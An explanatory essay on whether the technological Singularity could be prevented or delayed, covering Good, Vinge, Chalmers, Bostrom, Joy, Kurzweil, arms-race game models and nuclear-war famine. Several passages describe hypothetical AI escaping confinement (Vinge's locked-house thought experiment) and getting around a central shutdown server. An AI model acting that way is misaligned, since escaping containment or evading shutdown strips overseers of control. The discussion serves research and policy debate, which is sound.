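# Preventing or delaying the Singularity by catastrophe or political control

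## What the Singularity is and what could stop it

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines of greater than human intelligence drive further technological progress, so that forecasts drawn from earlier experience no longer apply. Since the 1960s most writers on the subject have argued about whether and when it will come. Fewer have asked whether anyone could stop or delay it, and whether anyone should try. Proposals include voluntary restraint, treaties, world government, sabotage and an AI built to hold back other AIs. A nuclear war might also stop or delay the Singularity without anyone intending it to.

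### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The basic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He welcomed the prospect, and the article opens by claiming that human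 survival depends on building such a machine early.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the same argument and drew a darker conclusion. His *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, relies mainly on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can simulate outcomes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same simulations at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals, and Vinge thought they would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

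Vinge also listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Banning only AI research would leave the other three open. Vinge thought progress through networks and interfaces was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing.

The speed of the process also determines how late an intervention can come. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop this acceleration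 well before that. But if progress follows anything like this pattern, a government that waits for clear signs of a runaway will have very little time left to act.

### Vinge on whether the Singularity can be avoided

The second part of Vinge's essay, "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?", first considers the possibility that the Singularity will never happen because machine intelligence is impossible. Vinge cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no computer can reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a machine might emulate a brain and still have no mind. He counters with a workshop that the Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, where the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological material. He admits that the workshop was unlikely to attract people who disagreed, since its subject was how to build a thinking machine.

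The participants disagreed about how close computer hardware was to matching the human brain. A minority believed that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which would put the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come if that last group was right, or if Penrose or Searle was. The sign would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further improvement required. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

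Vinge then argues that people would not choose to stop a Singularity that is possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he argues, work would continue because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage too great to forgo. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

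This argument about incentives has two disputable premises. The first is that getting there first is an advantage. That is plainly true of most steps in automation, but by Vinge's own account nobody controls what the last step produces, so a government that really believed this would gain nothing by winning the race. Vinge could answer that nobody knows beforehand which step is the last, and that every earlier step brings an advantage. That seems to me the stronger form of his case. The second premise is that any ban leaves somebody outside it. This is reasonable as a description of 1993, since universal fear does not by itself produce a universal, enforceable agreement, but Vinge gives no reason why such an agreement could never exist.

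Vinge also considers letting the machines arrive and then containing them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman devices so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge replies with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would find a way out. He also expects little from building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and human competition would favour the rival. Vinge thinks people still have some influence over how the Singularity begins because they can set the initial conditions, though, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

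### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's reasoning into a numbered argument with an explicit place for whatever might interrupt it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least average human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (He uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, a narrower sense than Vinge's.) The argument runs:

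1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then, absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, both deliberately cautious. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will learn to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by pointing out that engineers can keep improving the likely methods of making AI, such as machine learning. The third is Good's loop, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is better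 than its maker by a fixed ratio *r*, the gain after *n* generations is *r* to the power *n*. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. If he had defined it as anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would have been the nearly trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Under his definition, an opponent who thinks that superintelligence is impossible must reject a premise, while one who expects a war or a ban can accept the whole argument.

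Chalmers sorts the ways in which an intelligence explosion might fail to occur into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles concern the loop itself. Human intelligence might be near an upper limit, higher levels might exist that people are unable to build towards, or returns might diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of these. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers doubts that returns behave this way, because a modest advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for Alan Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas,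 cannot support a claim about growth sustained over many generations. Thorstad expects the loop to slow because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, energy and physics impose limits, and exponential growth in computing power has so far produced at best linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

A correlation obstacle would arise if machines kept getting better at an ability that drives their own improvement, such as programming, without becoming much better at science, diplomacy or war. Chalmers treats this as an open question, but he suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the explosion matter. A system that is poor at some task might still be good at building another system that excels at it.

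Some measurements of the loop now exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November 2026, examines how far coding agents speed up the AI company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not be due to ability alone, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The figures also don't bear directly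 on the symptom that Vinge named, which concerned hardware design rather than AI research tasks.

### Situational and motivational defeaters

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters proper, and Chalmers thinks they are the most serious of his three kinds of obstacle. He divides them using the principle that someone who is able to do something, sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if a capacity goes unused, either the circumstances were unfavourable or the motivation was insufficient.

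Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, either disasters or resource shortages. Chalmers says he cannot rule out a global war or nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives, or a disaster caused by the artificial systems themselves. He worries less about resources. Although most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or a similar resource, he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new ways to exploit energy.

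Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. As the Singularity gets closer, most people may not want to create AI or AI+. Relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology that one could develop, is a form of disinclination. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for it in 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed him. Active prevention uses legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thinks it is entirely possible but doubts that it could succeed indefinitely.

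AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors would not serve their interests, and they might be able to prevent others from building them. A believer in the Singularity can reply that it takes only one AI+ that greatly values creating greater ones. Chalmers grants this if that system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be in a position to control it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, later used this possibility to argue for a guardian AI.

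Chalmers concludes that the most likely defeaters, or things that could stop an intelligence explosion, are motivational. He does not argue for this ranking separately, and it seems to rest on a comparison of the possible defeaters. He has an answer to resource limits and can say only that disasters might happen, while reluctance or prevention could intervene at every stage, from the path to AI through to the path from AI+ to AI++. He adds that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all, so he is not claiming that motivation will probably stop an intelligence explosion.

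A footnote to the same passage explains part of the doubt. When Chalmers discussed these ideas with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention at home would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first, and from the American standpoint a Chinese AI+, for example, would be far riskier than an American one. Chalmers thought that an arms race might follow once governments understood what an intelligence explosion could mean. One conversation at a military academy is thin evidence about what states will do, but it does show that people close to the profession reached Vinge's argument, and that they could accept the danger and still see no reason for one country to stop alone.

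In one of the 26 published commentaries on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that people may well destroy themselves by disease, weapons or environmental damage before any singularity. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply*, "Perhaps so, perhaps not." He claims only that there will be a singularity unless defeaters prevent it, which leaves open how likely the defeaters are and how much harm they would do.

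### Preventing, delaying and reordering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives a general reason to expect most defeaters to be temporary. The conjecture, set out in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". On this view, research funding affects only when a capability arrives, because a neglected technology will eventually come within reach by some indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

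Bostrom does not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some possible technology stayed too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people could develop some important technology but never did while the rest of science went on. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone would be an example of the second case, so it could succeed only if the conjecture is false. A collapse that ended all research would not refute the conjecture, which applies only if research continues. The conjecture also implies that a selective ban gets harder to keep over time, because progress in neighbouring fields makes it easier to break.

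Discussions of "stopping" the Singularity often conflate three aims. Preventing it means ensuring that it never happens, so the measure must hold for as long as people are able to build the machines. A measure to delay it can be temporary, but the delay has value only if something useful happens in the interval or the extra years are worth having for their own sake. Reordering means changing what arrives before the Singularity, for instance by developing reliable methods of controlling AI before the most capable systems exist. One measure can serve more than one of these aims, and a measure that fails to prevent the Singularity may still delay it.

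Reordering technologies so that they arrive in a safer sequence, by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones, is called differential technological development. It is compatible with the completion conjecture. Bostrom notes that even if humanity eventually obtains every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which the technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do. Having a capability does not determine how, or whether, people will use it.

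Whether an order is safer, or a delay worthwhile, depends on what one is trying to avoid. In this literature that is usually existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, but so could a measure that stopped it, if the measure killed everyone or left humanity permanently poor or oppressed. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classes a collapse of global civilisation from which people recover as a setback, however terrible. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. By that reasoning, a collapse would kill an enormous number of people and delay the Singularity, and the survivors' descendants would face the same question again.

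Lasting prevention would seem to need something closer to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which might be a world government or a machine, that can prevent challenges to itself. Vinge's argument against bans depends on someone else being able to break them, and under a singleton no one else would have that power. The ban would last because of lock-in, which makes a state of affairs nearly impossible to reverse. But lock-in would also preserve the singleton's mistakes, since no one could correct it if it governed badly.

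## Giving up dangerous technologies voluntarily

Relinquishment would rely on developers' own restraint rather than a ban that a singleton could impose on everyone. Its best-known advocate is Bill Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent 25 years working on networks, microprocessors and a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He began to worry in 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them.

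### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because they share the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot could make copies of itself that make further copies. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that might displace people.

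Joy also worried about who would have this power. Making a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, so for a long time only states could do it. He thought the new technologies would not require rare materials or large facilities, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Government laboratories had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing these technologies for profit and had little reason to publicise the dangers.

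Joy considered space colonisation, but thought it would leave most people behind and that the colonists might take the problem with them. He also considered the shield of protective nanomachines that Eric Drexler had proposed, but feared it could attack the living world as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic course was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

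If knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction, as this argument assumes, a ban is hard to enforce, because inspectors have little to look for and a few people who carry on can undo everyone else's restraint. Joy recognized part of this problem. He wrote that a ban becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and that these technologies, unlike nuclear ones, do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, with new legal protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they faced serious personal consequences. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

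### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and often defended them against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that nobody could cancel a field such as nanotechnology, because it results from a long trend towards smaller components and many groups with different goals contribute to it. He wrote that giving up biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments, and that any company or country that gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

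In 2005 Kurzweil added a political objection. He argued that technology advances on so many fronts that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt it, and he expected even that to fail. Work would continue in secret and tend towards destructive uses, while the responsible researchers who might have built defences would no longer have access to the tools.

Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular things within a field while allowing the rest. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists agree not to build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment. Another proposal would require each replicating machine to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that the server's operators could stop it. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and defensive technologies.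 He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating their damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

This is a good argument against abandoning whole fields, but a weaker one against relinquishment in general. Stopping is economic suicide for a country only if its competitors carry on, so this is an argument against stopping alone. The prediction about underground work depends on how small a laboratory can do the work. It is plausible for an engineered virus, but much less so for anything that needs a nuclear reactor or a very large data centre. The world was able to learn from thousands of computer viruses because none of them was fatal to it.

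*Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises the same concern about secret development, although it rejects Vinge's idea that progress is inevitable. It holds that people can and should choose their future, but opposes direct attempts to prevent a singularity because they would push the work towards secretive agencies, political movements and global corporations.

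Kurzweil's reply is least convincing on AI, the technology that matters most for the Singularity. None of his examples of fine-grained relinquishment involves AI. He conceded in 2005 that an intelligent machine could find a way around a device such as the central server. He hoped instead that AI would absorb human values by developing gradually in an open market and merging with its users, but he admitted that this was vague. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that the book describes the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences, but does not adequately address the threats from AI. Yet a ban on superintelligence that left other AI research alone would be fairly fine-grained, and most of Kurzweil's arguments against giving up entire fields would not apply to it.

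### The question of enforcement

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) found both positions impractical. He doubted that anyone could enforce Kurzweil's selective prohibitions, since government agencies are slow and technology keeps reducing the money, education and intelligence needed to cause great destruction. He wrote that Joy and the writer Bill McKibben "fall short" on practical implementation. He argued that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

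The complaint is a little unfair to Joy, who discusses inspection and whistleblowing. But he does not say who would run the inspections or what would happen to a country that refused them. Kurzweil's regulators and police would have authority only within their own countries. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence, reviews both relinquishment and regulation but includes only regulation in its list of the most promising ideas.

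*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, offers nuclear power as a counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that enforcement must be totalitarian. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s, and no American reactor begun after 1978 came into service until 2023. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. This did not require a police state, and other industries kept growing. Progress also slowed abroad, where countries still build designs from before 1970. Heninger argues that this happened because most innovation in an industry takes place in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it does not usually reappear elsewhere.

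This is good evidence against the claim that only a dictatorship can stop a technology. But coal and gas could supply the same electricity, and a country that built more reactors than the United States gained no power over it. Governments may behave differently when they expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage.

### Precedents for restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that restraint in developing technology is common. By her account, from the 1970s to the 2000s US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Valuable technologies can be slow to arrive even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people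 commonly think.

Cases of people voluntarily giving up a dangerous technology are hard to count. Abandoned projects leave few records, and people later tend to assume the projects would never have worked, so the historical record probably understates restraint. But a list of technologies that nobody built will include many that nobody much wanted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter category, "resisted technological temptation", for cases where decision-makers had an incentive to go ahead but held back out of concern about harms that would not soon fall on them.

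The moratorium on recombinant DNA is the usual example of scientists restraining themselves. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that somebody would put toxin genes into a microbe that spreads easily. Research resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the moratorium with containment rules and a ban on the riskiest experiments. The pause was short, and the researchers had proposed it themselves and could meet the conditions for ending it. Their field was also small and had hardly any commercial products to protect, whereas large companies and many careers now depend on AI. In any case, the scientists wanted safety rules in place before the dangerous experiments and never aimed to give up genetic engineering, so Asilomar is a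 precedent for changing the order of research rather than abandoning a technology.

Heritable editing of human genes comes closer to relinquishment. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Grace finds the case notable because countries hold back without any explicit agreement, although she thinks the technology would make them more competitive. But any national advantage would take a generation to appear, and few prospective parents are asking for gene editing. Sandberg similarly says in *Differential Technology Development* that restrictions on human reproductive cloning have succeeded simply because demand is very low. Demand for AI, by contrast, is enormous, and developers can sell a better model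 within months.

The He case also shows that a norm can survive when one scientist breaks it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, so stopping nearly everyone was enough. That would not be enough if a single powerful AI could endanger the whole world.

Joy's model was the American renunciation of biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without asking for anything in return. According to Joy, the reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued a very large weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military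 facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to inspect a suspected laboratory. Joy wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but governments were still negotiating it when he wrote, and the talks collapsed in 2001. Sandberg nevertheless credits the strong taboo against these weapons with reducing their spread, at least for now. A ban on dangerous AI would also be hard to verify, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. The consequences of being cheated could be worse, too. The United States could give up biological weapons fairly safely because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A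 country that gave up superintelligence while a rival secretly built it might have no comparable protection.

Older examples need more caution. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted who could make and own guns, but farmers and feudal lords kept many. Accounts of restraint often wrongly describe these controls as a 250-year ban. Sandberg calls two similar stories, about Chinese bans on overseas trade and an Ottoman ban on printing, "highly debatable" in their content, length and effect. To the extent that the Japanese controls worked, they had the support of a single dominant government that faced no serious foreign threat for two centuries, and no government is in a similar position with AI. Japan rearmed after American warships ended its security in 1853.

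Software has been especially hard to restrict. In the 1990s the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption with export controls and largely failed, because code is easy to copy and online commerce was growing. A trained AI model is also a set of files, so a ban is much more likely to prevent its creation than to recall it afterwards.

Sandberg concludes from a longer list of cases that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. The most capable AI meets the first condition for now but plainly fails the second. It partly meets the third, because at several stages of the supply chain only a few companies can do the most advanced work, but they answer to different governments. Better algorithms could also reduce the hardware that developers need. Heninger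 replies that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause as money and talent moved to other industries, which is plausible but untested.

Sandberg also observes that bans restrain research and business more than use, because researchers and companies usually work in the open and want to avoid legal trouble. This makes a ban on advanced AI more workable as long as large companies develop it. He adds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective.

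### Is it a race?

Vinge treats AI as an arms race when he claims that someone else will always go ahead. Grace examines this with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and can spend one to build a weapon. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that both players lose everything if either one builds. The table gives the average gain or loss for one player.

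| This player / the rival | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Builds / holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back / holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds / builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back / builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, it is better whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. If destruction is certain, building is always worse. Grace compares this case to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they have an accurate idea of what would happen. At a 50% risk, the best choice is to do what the rival does. With the same figures, this holds for any risk between 45% and 90%. Below that range building is always better, and above it building is always worse.

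Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building AI. Treating extinction as worse lowers the 45% threshold. If extinction is 17 times as bad as losing to the rival, the threshold falls to 5%, the bottom of the 5–10% range that Grace reports as the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The 90% threshold stays the same, because once the rival is building, both players face the danger anyway and holding back only gives up the chance of winning. (The game assumes that a second builder adds no further risk, which is doubtful if competition makes both of them careless.) Fear of extinction can therefore make it rational for both sides to stop, but each still needs to know that the other has stopped, which is the least developed part of Joy's proposals.

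In a more elaborate model, Grace finds that holding back can be right even when a rival is racing. She assumes that AI built without adequate safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and that each side gets half the value of the other's safety research. The cautious side should then put everything into safety and give up any hope of being first, because a rival's victory with some safety is better than its own victory with none. Other plausible numbers give other answers, so the model mainly shows that racing is not the obvious choice people often think it is.

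### Vinge's claim after the precedents

Societies often give up large benefits out of caution, so Vinge's claim that the advantages are too great to forgo is wrong as a general view of technology. During the covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers did not run the first one until regulators had approved several vaccines. One reason not to make too much of such cases, according to AI Impacts, is that the benefits were spread across society and it is unclear how much of them any one company or official could have captured. AI companies, by contrast, expect to capture a great deal of the benefit from AI.

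The precedents are also shorter than prevention would require. Heninger says most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, with much less for a pause of a thousand. He doubts that a global police state would last any longer than ordinary regulation, because every institution has to persuade the next generation to keep it. A delay of several decades therefore looks possible, though it would take more than voluntary restraint by one country. There is much less evidence that permanent relinquishment is possible. Most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it, but the great powers did not, and none of the cases here shows a great power permanently giving up a technology it expected to be decisive against its rivals. Vinge's claim remains plausible for superintelligence if governments come to see it as decisive and cannot check on one another.

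## Nuclear war or another global catastrophe as a cause of delay

A big enough catastrophe would slow AI development whether or not governments trusted one another. A nuclear war could destroy data centres, power stations and the trade that supplies them, and many of the people who know how to run these facilities could starve afterwards. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a situational defeater. Whether it prevented the Singularity or only postponed it would depend on whether anyone survived and could rebuild.

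### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

In a talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered how his forecast might fail. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But he said that if it never came, planning more than fifty years ahead would make sense again.

Vinge blamed the failure on software. In what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to exploit faster hardware. Large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, demand for better chips falls, and manufacturers stop improving chips before reaching a physical limit. In 2040 elderly enthusiasts are still asking where the Singularity is. The growing share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help is evidence against this explanation, but what he thought would happen next does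 not depend on it.

Vinge described three possible futures. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress pushes states back into nuclear confrontation. A war lasting one "bad afternoon" sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and the survivors gradually die out. In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion and a well-educated civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and its heroes are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. Vinge thought the last future was the most probable.

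In the first of these futures, war comes after the Singularity has already failed, partly because there was no Singularity to relieve the environmental stress. So Vinge was not describing war as a way to stop AI. "The Wheel of Time" is closer to a delay, since each recovery would give people another chance to build the machines. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, including whether full recovery is possible, because history offers only one experiment. He was sceptical of the nuclear-winter claims of the 1980s, but thought no other threat involved so much talent aimed at destroying humanity. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would first require launch costs to fall at least tenfold.

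### A war over whether to build the machines

In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a war over "artilects", artificial intellects with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. He thinks people will split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who oppose building them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. As household robots get smarter, he expects the dispute to escalate from party politics to assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories.

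The Terrans then have a reason to strike first. Once artilects exist it will be too late to fight them, and the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. They plan to seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and exterminate the Cosmists. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions of people late this century.

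The Terrans' first strike is logical if they are right about the artilects, but the predicted death toll has much weaker support. De Garis extrapolates from about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If tolls grew twentyfold each century, 75 million deaths in 1945 would become 1.5 billion in 2045. But three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as this one would predict. His evidence that opinion is evenly divided comes from votes at his own talks, whose audiences are not representative of humanity. He also expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to favour artilects because neither can let the other get ahead, which suggests a war between states at least as much as one between ideologies.

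De Garis does not say who would win. A Terran victory would stop the machines only as long as the Terrans could control all the survivors, while a Cosmist victory would remove the opposition and might bring the machines sooner.

### Attacks on the technology and economic collapse

A government could also attack AI technology directly. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, consider nuclear strikes on AI research centres, electronic equipment and sources of electricity. To stop AI everywhere this way, a superpower would have to bomb its own laboratories. They think such an attack is extremely unlikely unless leaders believe an AI uprising has already begun.

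A variant would use nuclear explosions high above the ground, whose electromagnetic pulses could destroy all unshielded electronics. The pulses would not kill anyone directly, but they would stop fuel extraction, industry and the distribution of goods, which all depend on electronics. Mass starvation could follow unless societies had prepared for it. Turchin and his co-authors point out that the survivors might recover their technology and the ability to build AI, so even a successful attack would probably halt AI development only temporarily. Alternatively, the chaos could worsen until humanity died out. They call all destructive methods, from engineered recessions to global catastrophes, "impractical and morally unacceptable".

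A recession, the mildest of these methods, might not work. According to Turchin and colleagues, the global recession of 2008 had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development, and only an economic collapse that badly disrupted world trade could slow it much. They offer no measurements to support this. AI was also a much smaller and cheaper field in 2008. A recession now could do more damage to companies paying for very large data centres, though investment would probably recover when the economy did.

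### Famine after a nuclear war

Hunger would probably cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses an estimate that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could have too little food two years after the war. The low figure is for a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 fairly small weapons and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The high figure is for a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, with 4,400 weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot. In that case, the calories from the main crops fall by about 90% within three or four years. Both figures assume that countries stop trading food.

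The true toll could be far from these numbers. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, contrasts them with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and a less severe outcome. At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee examined the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets through the fires and the climate to how people react. The committee also judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the 5.3 billion estimate, so that estimate looks more like a bad case than a central one.

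The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon thinks famine after a nuclear war could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. In the abstract of his October lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he complains that no US federal agency has set up a research programme to reduce the uncertainty. A United Nations scientific panel is updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

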